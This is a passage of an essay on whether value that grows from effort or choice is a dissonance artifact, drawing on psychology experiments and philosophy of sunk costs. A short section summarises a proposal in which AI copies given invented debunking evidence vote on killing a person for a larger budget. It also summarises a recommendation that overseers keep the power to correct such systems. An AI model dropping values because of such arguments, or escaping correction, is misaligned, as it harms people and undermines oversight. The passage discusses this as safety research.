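Psychologists have also looked for dissonance in the effects of ordinary choices. In a method that Jack Brehm introduced in 1956, people rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating tends to go up and the rejected item's rating tends to go down. Lee and Holyoak (2023) note that researchers have commonly interpreted this as dissonance reduction. A person who has just given up something nearly as good as what she chose may feel better if she decides it wasn't so good.

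Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, raised a statistical objection. Ratings are imprecise, so a person may slightly prefer one of two items even though she rated them the same. Her choice reveals which one she already liked more. When she rates them again, she will tend to rate the chosen item higher, even if choosing it didn't change her preferences.

Their simplest example involves a person who gives an apple, a banana and a cherry the same rating. If she does have slight preferences among them, there are six possible orders. She then chooses the apple over the banana, which leaves three:

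- apple, banana, cherry
- apple, cherry, banana
- cherry, apple, banana

Suppose someone picks another fruit over a banana, then chooses between the banana and a cherry. Three rankings of the fruits are consistent with her first choice, and the cherry is ahead of the banana in two of them. If the rankings were equally likely to begin with, she should choose the cherry about two-thirds of the time, although her preferences have not changed. A researcher who expected an even split would wrongly conclude that rejecting the banana had made the person like it less. In a 2007 study of this kind, four-year-olds took the item they had previously rejected 37% of the time. That looks low compared with 50%, but it is close to the 33% we would expect from children whose preferences stayed the same.

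Chen and Risen then checked whether this happens in practice. They had 80 students rank 15 art prints twice and choose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth. Some made the choice before the second ranking, and others made it afterward. Even among those who chose afterward, the print they would later choose tended to rise in the second ranking and the other to fall, so the choice could not have caused that change.

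Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, produced the same pattern with simulated people whose preferences were fixed. The simulated ratings also moved apart more after difficult choices than after easy ones, a difference that psychologists had regarded as a prediction of dissonance theory.

Chen and Risen published a proof that, given a few reasonable assumptions, the method will always produce this pattern on average, even when people's preferences are fixed. But in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, Alós-Ferrer and Shi showed that the theorem is false in general by constructing a model in which people with fixed preferences can produce the opposite pattern. They still consider the method flawed, and they proved that the theorem holds when the two items start with identical ratings.

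Researchers have since developed designs that avoid the problem. In one, people believed they were choosing between vacation destinations that flashed on a screen for two thousandths of a second. The screen actually showed nonsense, so their choices could not reveal what they already liked. They still gave higher ratings afterwards to the destinations they thought they had picked.

Izuma and Murayama pooled four studies with suitable controls and found an average effect of d = 0.26, compared with 0.61 in an earlier meta-analysis of the older method. In *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) pooled 43 studies with 2,191 participants and found an average effect of d = 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49). They found no evidence of publication bias. Choosing something therefore probably makes people like it more, though by less than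 the older studies suggested.

Choice may not change preferences in every setting. Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, found no effect of past choices in a large preregistered experiment with lotteries for real money. Perhaps people find new reasons to like a vacation destination more easily than a lottery whose prizes and odds they can see.

Even a reliable effect of choice on preference would not show that dissonance is the cause. Self-perception theory predicts the same effect, because a person who sees herself choose something may conclude that she likes it. She may also notice an item's good points while she is deciding, before she has any choice to justify. So the restorer's attachment may have grown each time she turned down another boat, separately from any effect of sanding and varnishing.

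### Contrast

Effort might also raise value without anyone having to justify anything. Zentall (2010), in *Justification of Effort by Humans and Pigeons*, proposes that a reward seems better after something unpleasant because it brings a larger improvement. Suppose a person starts at zero, effort takes her down to $-e$, and the reward then takes her up to $r$. The improvement is

$$r-(-e)=r+e$$

The same reward therefore brings a larger improvement after harder work, and Zentall suggests that this increases the value of the reward and of anything that signals it.

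Klein, Bhatt and Zentall tested the idea in 2005 with a computer task. On half of the trials, one click on a blue square brought up two abstract shapes, and people had to learn which of the two was correct. On the other trials, they had to click 20 to 30 times to bring up a different pair. The researchers later asked them to choose between the two correct shapes. They chose the one that had taken more clicks 65.2% of the time, although neither shape now required extra work.

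Pigeons behaved in much the same way when they pecked for food. About 69.3% of the time, they chose a color that had followed 20 pecks over one that had followed a single peck. Zentall doubts that pigeons need to justify their behavior, so he prefers an explanation that covers both species. That is reasonable, but people could still justify their effort in ways that pigeons don't.

The contrast account also predicts that an unpleasant event should increase preference for what follows it, even when the event involves no effort. After training with six-second delays on some trials, pigeons made 66.3% of their choices in favor of the color that had followed the delay. In a similar experiment, children made 62.3% of theirs in favor of the shape that had followed a delay. These results are harder to explain by dissonance, since the children hadn't chosen to wait and had little to justify.

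Zentall even applies contrast to one of the founding experiments on dissonance. In 1959, Festinger and Carlsmith paid people either $1 or $20 to tell someone that a tedious task was interesting. Those who received $1 later rated the task as more interesting than those who received $20 did, supposedly because $1 was too little to justify the lie. Zentall suggests that the task may simply have looked worse in retrospect to people who had just received $20. This requires an adjustment to his model, in which earlier events change the value of a later reward, because here the reward changes the value of the earlier task.

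The pigeon results have replication problems too, as two other teams failed to find the effect after 20 pecks. Zentall replies that the effect often takes more training to appear than most of those birds received, and that the birds with longer training were already used to infrequent food, so 20 pecks may not have bothered them. He may be right, but these explanations came after the fact, like those dissonance researchers offered for the essay results, and they still need to be tested.

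Gerard and Mathewson's shock experiment also counts against contrast, but contrast may fit a long restoration better than it fits that experiment. Pigeons learn the preference over many repetitions, and the restorer has had nine years of cold mornings followed by the sight of a freshly varnished hull. So has the shipwright, and contrast therefore predicts that he should also have grown fonder of the boat, even though he was paid. But the boat was there during the misery as well as afterwards, so contrast explains more easily why the restorer loves the first sail of spring than why she would refuse a better boat to sail in.

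### Ownership and self-image

People tend to value a thing more once they own it, even if they did nothing to make it. If building something makes it feel like one's own, psychological ownership could explain the IKEA effect without people needing to justify their labor. If this explanation is right, ownership alone should have much the same effect as building, and the restorer should be more attached than the shipwright, who always knew he was working on someone else's boat.

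In *When and how does labour lead to love?*, Marsh, Kanngiesser and Hood tested explanations of this kind on young children. In the first experiment, children rated a foam monster on a five-point scale of smiley faces, then built an identical one from a kit and rated both. Five- and six-year-olds rated the monster they had built 0.82 points higher than they had first rated the original, while their rating of the original rose by only 0.36. When they had only used a ready-made monster as a counter in a board game, they did not clearly prefer it to an identical one. Three- and four-year-olds showed no clear preference for their own creations.

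In later experiments, five- and six-year-olds valued things more when they had made them, and ownership alone could not explain the effect. The amount of effort made no difference to the size of the effect, which counts against dissonance, since dissonance predicts that a harder task should need more justification. This is limited evidence about adults, though, and a craft task that suits a five-year-old can't be very hard. Dissonance could be too weak to notice over a few minutes of sticking on foam and still matter over nine years.

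Marsh and colleagues suggest that people value what they make because they connect it with their sense of who they are. This would explain why the effect appeared around the age of five, when children's self-concept goes through important stages. It also fits the low bids from students who took their Lego sets apart, since they no longer had a finished creation. The boat may have become part of how the restorer sees herself, as someone who saved an old boat. The shipwright could feel some of the same pride, even though he never owned it.

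Marsh, Gil and Kanngiesser (2022), in *The Influence of Collaboration and Culture on the IKEA Effect*, tested whether sharing the work weakens the effect. They paired 128 children in Britain and India. In half of the pairs, each child built a monster alone, and in the other half the two children built one together from half the pieces each. The children then divided ten coins among various toys to show how much they would pay for each. On average, they raised the value of a monster they had built by 1.06 coins and lowered that of an identical one by 0.27. The effect did not differ significantly between shared and individual work, or between the two countries.

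Sharing the monster didn't weaken the effect, which suggests that the effect doesn't depend on a child's exclusive claim to it. But "ours" may feel as good as "mine" to a six-year-old, so the result doesn't rule out psychological ownership. The result is also another sign that the amount of labor matters little, since the children who worked together had half as many pieces to attach. Some evidence suggests that adults who feel more ownership of what they made also value it more, but this evidence is correlational, and people might come to feel that a thing is theirs because they like it.

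### Effort as a sign of quality

People can also use effort as evidence of quality. Justin Kruger and colleagues called this the effort heuristic in 2004, after finding that people rated a poem more highly when they believed it had taken longer to write. The heuristic is often sensible, because careful work takes time. The restorer may reason that a hull that took nine years must be sounder than one that a yard finished in six months.

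In this account, the restorer's merit belief changes, but not because she is trying to feel better about the nine years. She could reach the same conclusion about a stranger's boat. The shipwright and a buyer who hears how long the work took should make the same inference. The effect should also be strongest when quality is hard to judge directly, and a competent surveyor's report should reduce it. If the restorer accepts the report and is no more willing to trade, her belief about quality was probably not what kept her attached.

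The children's results count against this explanation for the IKEA effect, since more effort did not make them value their monsters more. But the children could see that the two monsters were identical, so they had little reason to judge quality by effort. Adults judging a hull under several coats of paint have more reason to rely on effort.

### A learned liking for effort

The restorer may also have come to enjoy the work itself. People and animals rewarded for hard tasks become more willing to work hard on other tasks, a finding the psychologist Robert Eisenberger called "learned industriousness." If effort repeatedly comes before something good, it may become less unpleasant or even pleasant in itself. Zentall suggests that contrast could also produce this greater persistence, because an easy task feels easier after a hard one.

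If this account is right, the restorer's enthusiasm should carry over to other projects. She might buy another rotten hull after launching this one, and the shipwright might take up furniture restoration when he retires. The account doesn't obviously explain why she would refuse to exchange this boat for a better one, unless the better one needed too little work to keep her occupied. The liking also doesn't reliably appear within a single session. In Zheng and Tang's button-pressing experiment, people reported liking the harder levels less.

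An assistant could test this possibility more easily than most of the others by finding out whether the restorer would consider a different boat that needed work. If she would, the assistant would learn something about how she likes to spend her time that it would not learn from her refusal to trade for a finished boat.

Several of these processes could have contributed to the same attachment, and the label "dissonance artifact" fits some of them much better than others.

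| Explanation | What it alters in the restorer | Would "dissonance artifact" be a fair term? |
|---|---|---|
| Dissonance | Her opinion of the boat or her liking for it, which rises to relieve discomfort | Yes, for the part that the discomfort added |
| Self-persuasion or self-perception | Her opinion of the boat, after she argues for it or sees herself choose it | No, though her reasons may be poor |
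| Contrast | How good the boat, or sailing it, feels after unpleasant work | No, though the extra pleasure comes from the order of events and not from the boat's qualities |
| Psychological ownership | Her feeling that the boat is hers | No |
| Self-image | The boat's place in her idea of who she is | No, unless she gave it that place to relieve discomfort |
| Effort as a sign of quality | Her merit belief about the boat | No, but the belief may be false |
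| Learned liking for effort | Her enjoyment of hard work, on this boat or another | No |

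## What would make a value a dissonance artifact

We need a stricter definition to decide whether to call the restorer's attachment an artifact. We can start by asking whether she would value the boat this much if she had no effort to justify. Suppose an uncle had left her the same boat, already restored. If she would happily have traded that one for a better boat, her nine years of work explain why she is more attached to the one she restored.

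But many things that nobody would call artifacts depend on past effort in the same way. After nine years, the restorer can run a hand along a plank and feel whether its curve is true, and she admires her hull partly for curves she wouldn't have noticed if she had inherited the boat. She may also be close to the man at the next mooring because he helped her turn the hull over. Still, the curves she notices are real, and she likes the man for how he behaved.

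Effort may even make success more valuable. Kauppinen, in *Prudence, Sunk Costs, and the Temporally Extended Self*, compares two women who each obtain a complete brachiosaurus skeleton in Peru. Ellie studied the literature, raised the money and dug for two weeks. Florence sat in a bar while a stray dog brought her the bones. Kauppinen argues that success adds more to Ellie's life because it came from her own effort and skill. If that is right, Ellie has good reason to prize her skeleton more than Florence prizes hers, and the counterfactual test would wrongly count the difference as an artifact.

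A better question is how strong the restorer's attachment would be if she had still spent the nine years but hadn't needed to justify them. Suppose a boatyard had offered her a job in her second year because of her joinery. She would then have had a good reason to think she wasn't wasting her time on an ordinary boat. If her attachment would have grown just as strong anyway, relief from discomfort probably didn't cause it to grow.

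A value is therefore a dissonance artifact to the extent that it rose because that relieved discomfort about a cost, and not in response to the thing itself. Both conditions matter, because discomfort might send the restorer back to the hull to look for merits, and she might find its deck line unusually graceful. Dissonance would have started the change, but her higher opinion would rest on the deck line, and she would give up that opinion if someone showed her that the line was clumsy.

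"The thing itself" has to include its history. Otherwise, every keepsake would fail the second condition, since people keep a dead friend's watch because it belonged to the friend.

A person can also stop responding to the thing in a less obvious way, by changing her standards instead of her beliefs about it. *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2020) discusses a car buyer who ranks fuel efficiency above an elegant interior because she has a long commute. If she can't get the efficient car, she may sensibly buy the elegant one, but she has no reason to decide that efficiency matters less, because her commute is no shorter. Similarly, the restorer might accept every line of the survey but decide that speed was never important in a boat. If she still sails as she did before, this change of standards is as suspect as a false belief about the planks.

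An artifact can still happen to be correct. The social theorist Jon Elster makes this point about wishful thinking in *Sour grapes – utilitarianism and the genesis of wants* (1982). Someone may have good reasons to expect a promotion but expect it only because he wants it, so that he would have expected it even without those reasons. Similarly, the boat could be as good as the restorer thinks, even if she thinks so only because thinking otherwise would be painful.

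A value can also be an artifact in part. Eyster, Li and Ridout (2021), in *A Theory of Ex Post Rationalization*, give a model that shows how. Bob has paid $100 for a ticket to a basketball game. Seeing the game is worth $180 to him, but on the day there is a snowstorm, and he would pay $200 to avoid the drive. He should stay home, but then he has to admit that the ticket was a mistake. If he valued the game at $300, the ticket and the drive would together be just worth it. He can therefore escape the regret by going and adopting that higher value. In the model, his choice depends on a weighted average of the two values:

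$$(1-\gamma)\times 180+\gamma\times 300$$

Here $\gamma$ is the weight, between 0 and 1, that he puts on justifying his earlier choice. If $\gamma$ is 1/4, he acts as if the game were worth $210 to him, which is enough to make him drive there. He would have valued the game at $180 anyway, so only the other $30 is an artifact.

Bob also needs a believable preference to adopt. Eyster and colleagues imagine that he has instead paid $100 for a financial option that would lose him another $20 if he exercised it in a snowstorm. He lets it expire because he can't persuade himself that he likes having less money. A boat owner can much more easily persuade himself that he likes boating.

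### Three kinds of extra value

When effort makes the restorer value her boat more, it may have raised her merit belief, changed her taste or given her a special attachment. Her attitude to a sister ship from the same yard, in the same condition but restored by a stranger, would help show which of these happened. If her merit belief has risen, she will think the surveyors underrate both boats. If her taste has changed, so that she now likes heavy, slow boats, she will enjoy sailing either one without thinking that other people should. If she has a special attachment, she will refuse to swap her boat for the sister ship.

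Philosophers discuss special attachments under the name "sentimental value". *On Sentimental Value* (2025), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, gives the example of a grandmother's necklace, which would have no such value if the owner had found the same necklace in a shop. Fletcher (2009), in *Sentimental Value*, argues that a thing can be valuable for its own sake because of its connections, for instance because someone acquired or used it during a significant experience. Nine years of restoration would presumably create such a connection.

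Fletcher also describes mistaking this kind of value for merit, as when a parent thinks a child's painting is good because they are fond of it. The parent misjudges the painting's quality but isn't wrong to want to keep it.

Fletcher expects people with a special attachment to an object to refuse to trade it for a slightly better source of pleasure, but to accept a good enough offer. They could then reasonably regret the loss. The restorer might sell the boat to pay for an operation and miss it for years, which would make little sense if the boat had only been a means to pleasant weekends.

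The same division applies to the students who folded origami cranes and expected others to bid about as much as they did. They were almost certainly wrong, since Norton and colleagues found that outsiders bid far less than makers did for similar work. So the students overestimated their cranes' merit. Their wish to keep the cranes need not have been a mistake, since a student could know that her crane was worthless to everyone else and still want it as a souvenir.

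A maker's bid could reflect both her belief in the object's merit and her attachment or taste. Researchers could try to separate these by telling makers what outsiders had bid and letting them bid again. If a maker lowered her bid, the drop would roughly measure how much had rested on her belief in the object's merit. Anything still above the outsiders' price would more likely come from attachment or taste.

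Dissonance could produce any of the three, and so could something else.

### How artifacts differ from similar things

The closest concept in philosophy to a dissonance artifact is the adaptive preference, which Elster also discusses in his book *Sour Grapes* (1983). In the fable, a fox can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. He stops wanting them only because he can't have them, yet if only satisfied wants count, keeping them from him does no harm. Elster calls a preference adaptive when it has adjusted to the available options, and he names dissonance reduction as one mechanism that could cause this adjustment "behind my back".

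The fox and the restorer may therefore share a mechanism, but the fox is adjusting to something he can't have, while the restorer is adjusting to the nine years she has already spent. She can also sell her boat whenever she likes. Elster argues that if a person is free to do something, and knows that she is free not to, necessity can't have shaped her wish to do it. By this standard the restorer's preference for keeping the boat isn't adaptive, though it may still be a dissonance artifact. Elster also thinks adaptive preferences can reverse when circumstances do. The fox might like grapes again if someone lowered the branch, but the restorer's circumstances can't reverse in the same way because she can't get those years back.

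Elster contrasts adaptive preferences with deliberate character planning, in which a person notices that she wants more than she can have and sets out to change her wants. He thinks planners usually try to like what they have, while people with adaptive preferences usually belittle what they can't have. A man in a disappointing marriage might learn to appreciate his wife's good points, or he might dwell on the faults of the women who rejected him. Like a planner, the restorer thinks more of what she has, but she never set out to. If she had deliberately looked for things to enjoy about the boat and found them, her new liking would be a response to the boat and not an artifact.

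Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, argues that Elster doesn't draw this line clearly, because planned changes have causes too and many wants that form unconsciously, such as hunger, are harmless. Colburn's own test is whether the influence is covert, meaning it could no longer explain the preference if the person knew about it. The fox can't sincerely believe that the grapes are sour while knowing that he believes it only because they are out of reach.

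Colburn's test works well for an inflated merit belief, because the restorer could hardly think, "The hull is sound because it would upset me if it weren't." The test is less helpful for a special attachment. Colburn's examples of ordinary, open explanations include a person who plays the harp because he devoted himself to learning it years ago and wants to fulfill that ambition. The restorer can say "I gave this boat nine years" just as openly, and that may remain her reason for keeping the boat even after she learns about dissonance.

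In *Sour grapes and character planning*, Bovens argues that character planning leaves a person's preferences coherent but sour grapes does not. This suggests a check on the restorer. If she praises heavy steering in her own boat but complains about it in everyone else's, she probably hasn't acquired a general taste for it.

Sunk-cost reasoning means continuing with something because of money, time or effort that can't be recovered. People can do this without valuing the thing any more than before. Eyster and colleagues quote an Irish Republican Army leader who was asked in 1978 whether the years of violence had been worth it. "Virtually nothing has been achieved," he said, but they couldn't give up and admit that their dead had died for nothing. He gave the deaths as a reason to continue without claiming that they had achieved anything. Bob, by contrast, drives through the snow because he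 has talked himself into liking basketball more, so a dissonance artifact can also lead someone to honor a sunk cost.

But caring about past effort isn't always sunk-cost reasoning. Kauppinen counts a past investment as sunk only if nothing the person can do will make a noteworthy difference to its value. If the only buyer for the restorer's boat planned to scrap it, she could object to the sale without committing any fallacy, because it would destroy what her nine years of work had achieved.

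The endowment effect is the extra value that ownership alone adds, so it would apply even to the boat inherited from the uncle. Norton and colleagues cite the low bids for dismantled Lego sets as evidence that the endowment effect can't explain their results. Only the attachment the restorer feels beyond what she would have felt for the inherited boat could be an artifact of her work.

Acquiring a taste through practice takes effort, but practice usually teaches people to notice things they missed before. A restorer with a trained eye should be able to tell which of two strangers' boats has the better-built hull, but dissonance alone would not give her that ability. It can be harder to tell an acquired taste from a dissonance artifact when people train themselves to like something by acting as if they already do. *Acquired Taste*, an encyclopedia entry, notes that people may do this out of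 a sincere wish to appreciate more, but may also deceive themselves, as when someone wrongly believes that she appreciates contemporary art.

### Four cases

Much of the restorer's attachment to the boat may have nothing to do with dissonance. She has a trained eye, a cabin that fits her and nine years of memories aboard. If she believes the surveyors are wrong, that belief is the most likely artifact, because agreeing with them would be painful. Even that belief might come from the ordinary assumption that careful work produces a good hull.

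Suppose a student endures a brutal initiation into a club and then calls its dull meetings fascinating. His enthusiasm is close to a pure case of a dissonance artifact, especially if he found similar meetings dull before he joined and the ordeal taught him nothing about them. It would still be an artifact if the club had designed the initiation to produce loyalty, because his own discomfort would have produced the enthusiasm. His affection for another recruit who looked after him that night is different because it is a response to what the recruit did, even though he might never have felt it without the hazing.

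A lawyer leaves her practice to join a religious order, and ten years later her faith is stronger than when she resigned. The faith she had when she resigned can't be an artifact of the sacrifice, because it was her reason for giving up her career. She may have resigned partly to make it harder to turn back. Elster calls this precommitment and compares it to people who marry so that they won't leave each other on a whim. But he warns that a preference that first leads someone to close off her options may later depend on their being closed. Only the increase in her faith since she resigned is in question, and some of that may come from experiences in the order that she finds convincing. The part most likely to be an artifact is any certainty she gained by thinking about what she had lost, without new experience or argument to support it.

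A man hates every hour of a climb and a month later calls it the best week of his life. His later judgment isn't a dissonance artifact just because it came after the climb. He may value having reached the summit, which he could only do afterwards, and on Kauppinen's view the difficulty makes that success worth more. If he now remembers enjoying the cold and the fear, he is wrong about his own past, and dissonance is one possible reason. If he hates his next climb just as much while he is on it, he has probably not learned to like climbing, though he may still be glad to have climbed.

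## Whether a value's origin counts against it

Suppose that part of the restorer's attachment to her boat really is a dissonance artifact. Someone who thinks her assistant should ignore that part could argue as follows:

1. Dissonance reduction produced this part of her attachment.
2. Dissonance reduction does not respond to how much a thing is worth.
3. A value that comes from such a process gives a person no reason to act on it.
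4. So the assistant should discount this part of her attachment.

The evidence on effort and dissonance leaves the first premise uncertain for any real person, but here we can assume it is true to see what follows.

Debunking arguments about values are modeled on simpler cases about beliefs. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, adapt one such case from the philosopher Richard Joyce. Someone believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discovers that she was given a pill designed to make her believe it. Her belief could still be true, and in fact it is, since one species grows in the northwest, but she no longer has any basis for it. Dale and Saad call the news about the pill an undercutting defeater, meaning that it removes the support for a belief without showing that the belief is false.

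If the restorer learned that dissonance had produced her high opinion of the hull, she should likewise become less confident in that opinion, but she shouldn't conclude that the hull is bad. She should look for other evidence, such as the surveyors' reports. If the boat had since come through a gale without leaking, she would have a new reason to think well of the hull, and the origin of her opinion would matter much less.

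### Whether dissonance responds to worth

For merit beliefs, the second premise if anything understates the problem with dissonance. Nine years spent restoring a magnificent boat would need no justification, but the worse the boat is, the more the restorer's opinion of it has to rise to justify those years. Dissonance is therefore misleading about the boat's quality, rather than just uninformative.

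This assumes that she can be wrong about the boat's worth. She can clearly be wrong about whether the planks are sound. It is less clear that there is a correct amount for her to love the boat that doesn't depend on what she or anyone else cares about.

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues against realism, the view that some things are valuable independently of all our attitudes. She starts from the claim that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value. For example, most people think they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and creatures with that tendency leave more descendants. She then asks realists how this influence relates to the independent truths about value they believe in.

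If realists say that there is no relation between natural selection's influence on our values and the truth about what is valuable, then our values might be correct, but only by luck. Realists could answer that careful reflection corrects the errors. Street replies that reflection can only test some value judgments against others, so if selection has distorted them all, the judgments we use as tests are distorted too.

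Realists can instead say that selection favored ancestors who could recognize what was truly valuable. Street thinks this is poor science. Ancestors who looked after their children would have had more surviving descendants whether or not they really ought to have looked after them. That explanation is simpler and clearer, and it tells us more about why people ended up with these values rather than others.

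Street escapes the dilemma by making value depend on our attitudes. In the version she uses as an example, a person has a reason to do something if the judgment that they have that reason would survive a thorough test against all their other judgments. People can still make mistakes on this view. A man who thinks it is acceptable to treat outsiders worse is wrong if that opinion would not survive such a test.

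If Street is right, the second premise is a much weaker objection to the restorer's fondness for her boat. There would have been no prior fact about how much she ought to love it, so dissonance could not have led her to get that fact wrong. We would instead have to test her attachment against her other values. It might fail that test if, say, she cared far more about long ocean passages that this boat could never make.

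A realist can resist this conclusion about dissonance more easily than about evolution. Street says her dilemma would work for any cause of our values that meets two conditions. The influence must be so extensive that calling it a distortion would leave us knowing almost nothing about value, and there must be a better scientific explanation of it than the claim that it tracks the truth. Dissonance easily meets the second condition but not the first. It may have inflated the restorer's opinion of her boat, but it presumably hasn't distorted her views on friendship, honesty and most other things. A realist can therefore call it a distortion without becoming a skeptic, and the restorer can use her many unaffected views to check her attachment to the boat.

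Realists have also answered the original dilemma. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to a link between moral attitudes and moral facts all fail. Even if he is right about evolution, his argument would not vindicate values produced by dissonance, because dissonance raises people's opinion of a thing most when the thing least deserves it.

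Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, takes a different approach that applies better here. He picks a normative claim and argues that realists can accept one side of Street's dilemma if the claim is true and the other side if it is false. We could reason similarly about the boat. If it is good for people to love what they have worked on, dissonance has moved the restorer toward a good attitude, although it would have had the same effect even if such love were not good. If it is not good, she is mistaken. To decide which is the case, we have to consider whether such love is good, which we can't learn from the history of her attachment.

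*Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) describes another common reply to Street, that her argument would also make reasons for belief depend on our attitudes, which seems absurd. Street accepts in a note that her argument probably extends that far. This is awkward for anyone who wants to use her view on either side of this debate, because the claim that you should doubt a belief if its cause had nothing to do with the truth is itself about reasons for belief.

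Origins can still matter on Street's view. Dale and Saad imagine a person who believes that wasting food is always wrong but would give up this belief if she reflected with full information about how it evolved. If moral truth depends on what survives her reflection, the facts about evolution are evidence against her belief. Similarly, if a restorer would be embarrassed to learn that discomfort had produced her devotion, and would give up her devotion as a result, its origin matters by her own standards.

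### Debunking by machine

Dale and Saad write about evolution rather than dissonance, but their main concern is what AI systems should aim at. They argue that debunking arguments matter whichever aim developers choose. If a system is supposed to do what people want, people may want it to take such arguments into account, or to defer to experts who do. If it combines many people's preferences, the arguments could change those preferences or affect whose preferences should count. If it is supposed to do what is morally right, the arguments could rule out some candidates for what is right.

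They also think the right aim can depend on what the system is able to do. There may be nothing wrong with a personal assistant following its user's preferences if she is the only person it can significantly affect. A system that could shape the whole future of humanity should not depend on one person's whims. The restorer's assistant is close to the first case, but it would be less so if she wanted to take paying passengers out in a hull she overrated.

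The argument from dissonance has an advantage over the most ambitious evolutionary arguments, which try to debunk all our values at once. Dale and Saad consider those the least plausible, partly because it may be more reasonable to reject an argument than to give up so much of what we believe. The argument from dissonance challenges only some values, and often only part of their strength.

Dale and Saad discuss an argument by the philosopher François Jaquet that people's bias against other species comes from tribal tendencies and is therefore unjustified. But an AI that learned to accept this argument might also reject everything else that comes from tribal tendencies, which could include warranted beliefs about the importance of friends and family. The corresponding mistake about effort would be for an AI to learn from hazed recruits that suffering inflates loyalty, and then to disregard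 a father's devotion to a daughter he has nursed through years of illness.

They therefore recommend that AI systems err on the side of changing their values too little in response to debunking arguments, and that human overseers be able to correct them. Responding badly to such an argument could make a safe AI dangerous, whereas responding well would not make a dangerous one safe. Among other things, they suggest a parliament of AIs with different outlooks that acts only when most or all members agree. To test this, they propose giving three copies of GPT-4 different moral theories, along with invented evidence that the belief that early death is bad has a debunking evolutionary origin. The copies would then vote on whether to kill a person in exchange for a slightly larger budget, and the parliament would pass the test if at least one voted against.

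Nothing that terrible can happen over a boat, so the case for caution is weaker. Still, if the assistant wrongly talks the restorer into selling, she may never be able to buy the boat back, whereas if it wrongly leaves her attachment alone, she has an ordinary boat that she can sell next year.

### Whether the past can give reasons

Even if dissonance reduction makes people value things regardless of their worth, it may leave the restorer with an attachment she has good reason to have. Several philosophers think that facts like her nine years of work can give people such reasons.

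Thomas Kelly defends one version in *Sunk costs, rationality, and acting for the sake of the past* (2004). In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *When is it rational to honor sunk costs?* (2004), he considers people who made sacrifices for a valuable project that they can no longer complete. We can't change what they did, but we can keep their efforts from having been in vain by finishing the project, which Kelly calls redeeming their efforts. If a previous owner had died halfway through restoring the boat, the restorer could reasonably have finished it partly for that owner's sake.

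The philosopher Brian Weatherson (2004), in *Sunk Costs*, finds the idea interesting but asks which past actions are worth redeeming. His example is the baseball player Tony Clark, whom the Boston Red Sox kept playing long after he had shown that he wouldn't justify his $5 million salary. Playing him every day did nothing to make signing him worthwhile.

Liu (2024) offers part of an answer in *Prudential Redemption and Its Significance*. Liu argues that a later success redeems an earlier loss only if something gained from the loss, such as a skill or a lesson, helps to bring about the success or is part of what makes it good. In one example, Ayumi, a songwriter, moves to Los Angeles, fails to make a career, and meets a loving partner in the coffee shop where she works to pay the rent. Her happiness does not redeem her sacrifices for music, because music plays no part in the relationship.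 If the couple began playing music together, her happiness would redeem those sacrifices a little.

Liu thinks redemption reduces how much a bad period counts against a life as a whole. Ben, a former alcoholic, can join a prestigious law firm or work for a charity that helps young offenders with addictions. Liu gives his drinking years a value of −50, the firm 50 and the charity 30. If $w$ is the weight that the drinking years keep after he takes a job, the totals are

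$$\text{firm: } -50+50=0 \qquad\qquad \text{charity: } -50w+30$$

Joining the firm redeems none of his past, so $w$ stays at 1. If joining the charity fully redeems it, $w$ falls to 0 and the charity wins by 30 to 0. The charity wins whenever $w$ is below 0.6, so the charity job has to remove more than 40% of the weight of those years. Redemption is therefore a reason that other considerations can outweigh. Liu also avoids treating it as a good in its own right, since people would then have a reason to ruin parts of their lives to redeem them later.

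This argument gives the restorer less reason to keep the boat than it first appears to. She has already restored it. If she sold it to someone who sailed it every weekend, her work would not have been in vain, and she could use her joinery skills on another boat. Redeeming her work gave her a reason to finish the boat, and gives her one to keep it from being scrapped, but it hardly requires her to own it for the rest of her life.

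Kelly's idea also comes uncomfortably close to dissonance. Marginal Revolution reports Gilbert Harman's observation that people often adopt new goals tailored to make their past efforts useful. *Prudence, Sunk Costs, and the Temporally Extended Self* accepts this as a way of giving the past some value, but only if the new goal is worthwhile. A person who has talked herself into a goal can't take her enthusiasm as proof that the goal is worthwhile.

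Robert Nozick gave a more practical defense of honoring sunk costs. If a woman knows she hates to waste a ticket, she can buy one on Friday to make sure she goes to the concert on Saturday, as Prindle Institute (2022) explains. Knowing that she will feel bound to follow through may also make her more careful about what she starts. Weatherson compares such strategies to winning a game of chicken by throwing the steering wheel out the window, which works well until circumstances change. The restorer's stubbornness may have been useful in the sixth winter, when the hull was still bare and she was tempted to quit. Now that the boat is finished, the fact that stubbornness once helped her is no reason to refuse a better boat.

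Doody, in *The Sunk Cost “Fallacy” Is Not a Fallacy*, goes further and defends a motive very like the one behind dissonance. People want to tell a plausible and flattering story about themselves, in which their choices did not turn out badly. Doody argues that this is why a man who bought a $100 opera ticket feels he ought to use it, while a man who received the ticket by mistake instead of $100 in change does not, although both lost the same amount. We are social creatures who need others to see us as good teammates, so it is not unreasonable to care about such stories. If nothing more important is at stake, going to the opera to preserve such a story need not be irrational.

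It would be hard to deny that the restorer has some reason of this kind, but it is the wrong kind of reason for a belief about the boat's merit. It might justify her in presenting the boat to the yacht club as a success, although it doesn't make the planks any sounder. A flattering story also has to be believable, and she might find a better one in which she learned a trade on an ordinary boat and then moved on to a fine one.

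Sticking with an earlier choice can also be reasonable when a person has no settled preference between the options. According to a summary by IESE, a business school, a paper by Shlomi Sher, Johannes Müller-Trede and Craig McKenzie suggests that people in this position stick with their choice to keep their decisions consistent. This could explain why the restorer turns down a boat that is faster but less comfortable. It is a weaker explanation if the other boat is better in every way she cares about.

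### Particular things

G. A. Cohen's *Rescuing conservatism* (2011) supports the restorer more directly. It defends a bias toward keeping what is valuable, even when we could replace it with something more valuable. A person can value a thing as the particular valuable thing it is, and not only for the amount of value in it, or she can value it for its special relation to her. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Finding Oneself in the Other*, the book that contains the essay, points out that Cohen does not think this bias is absolute.

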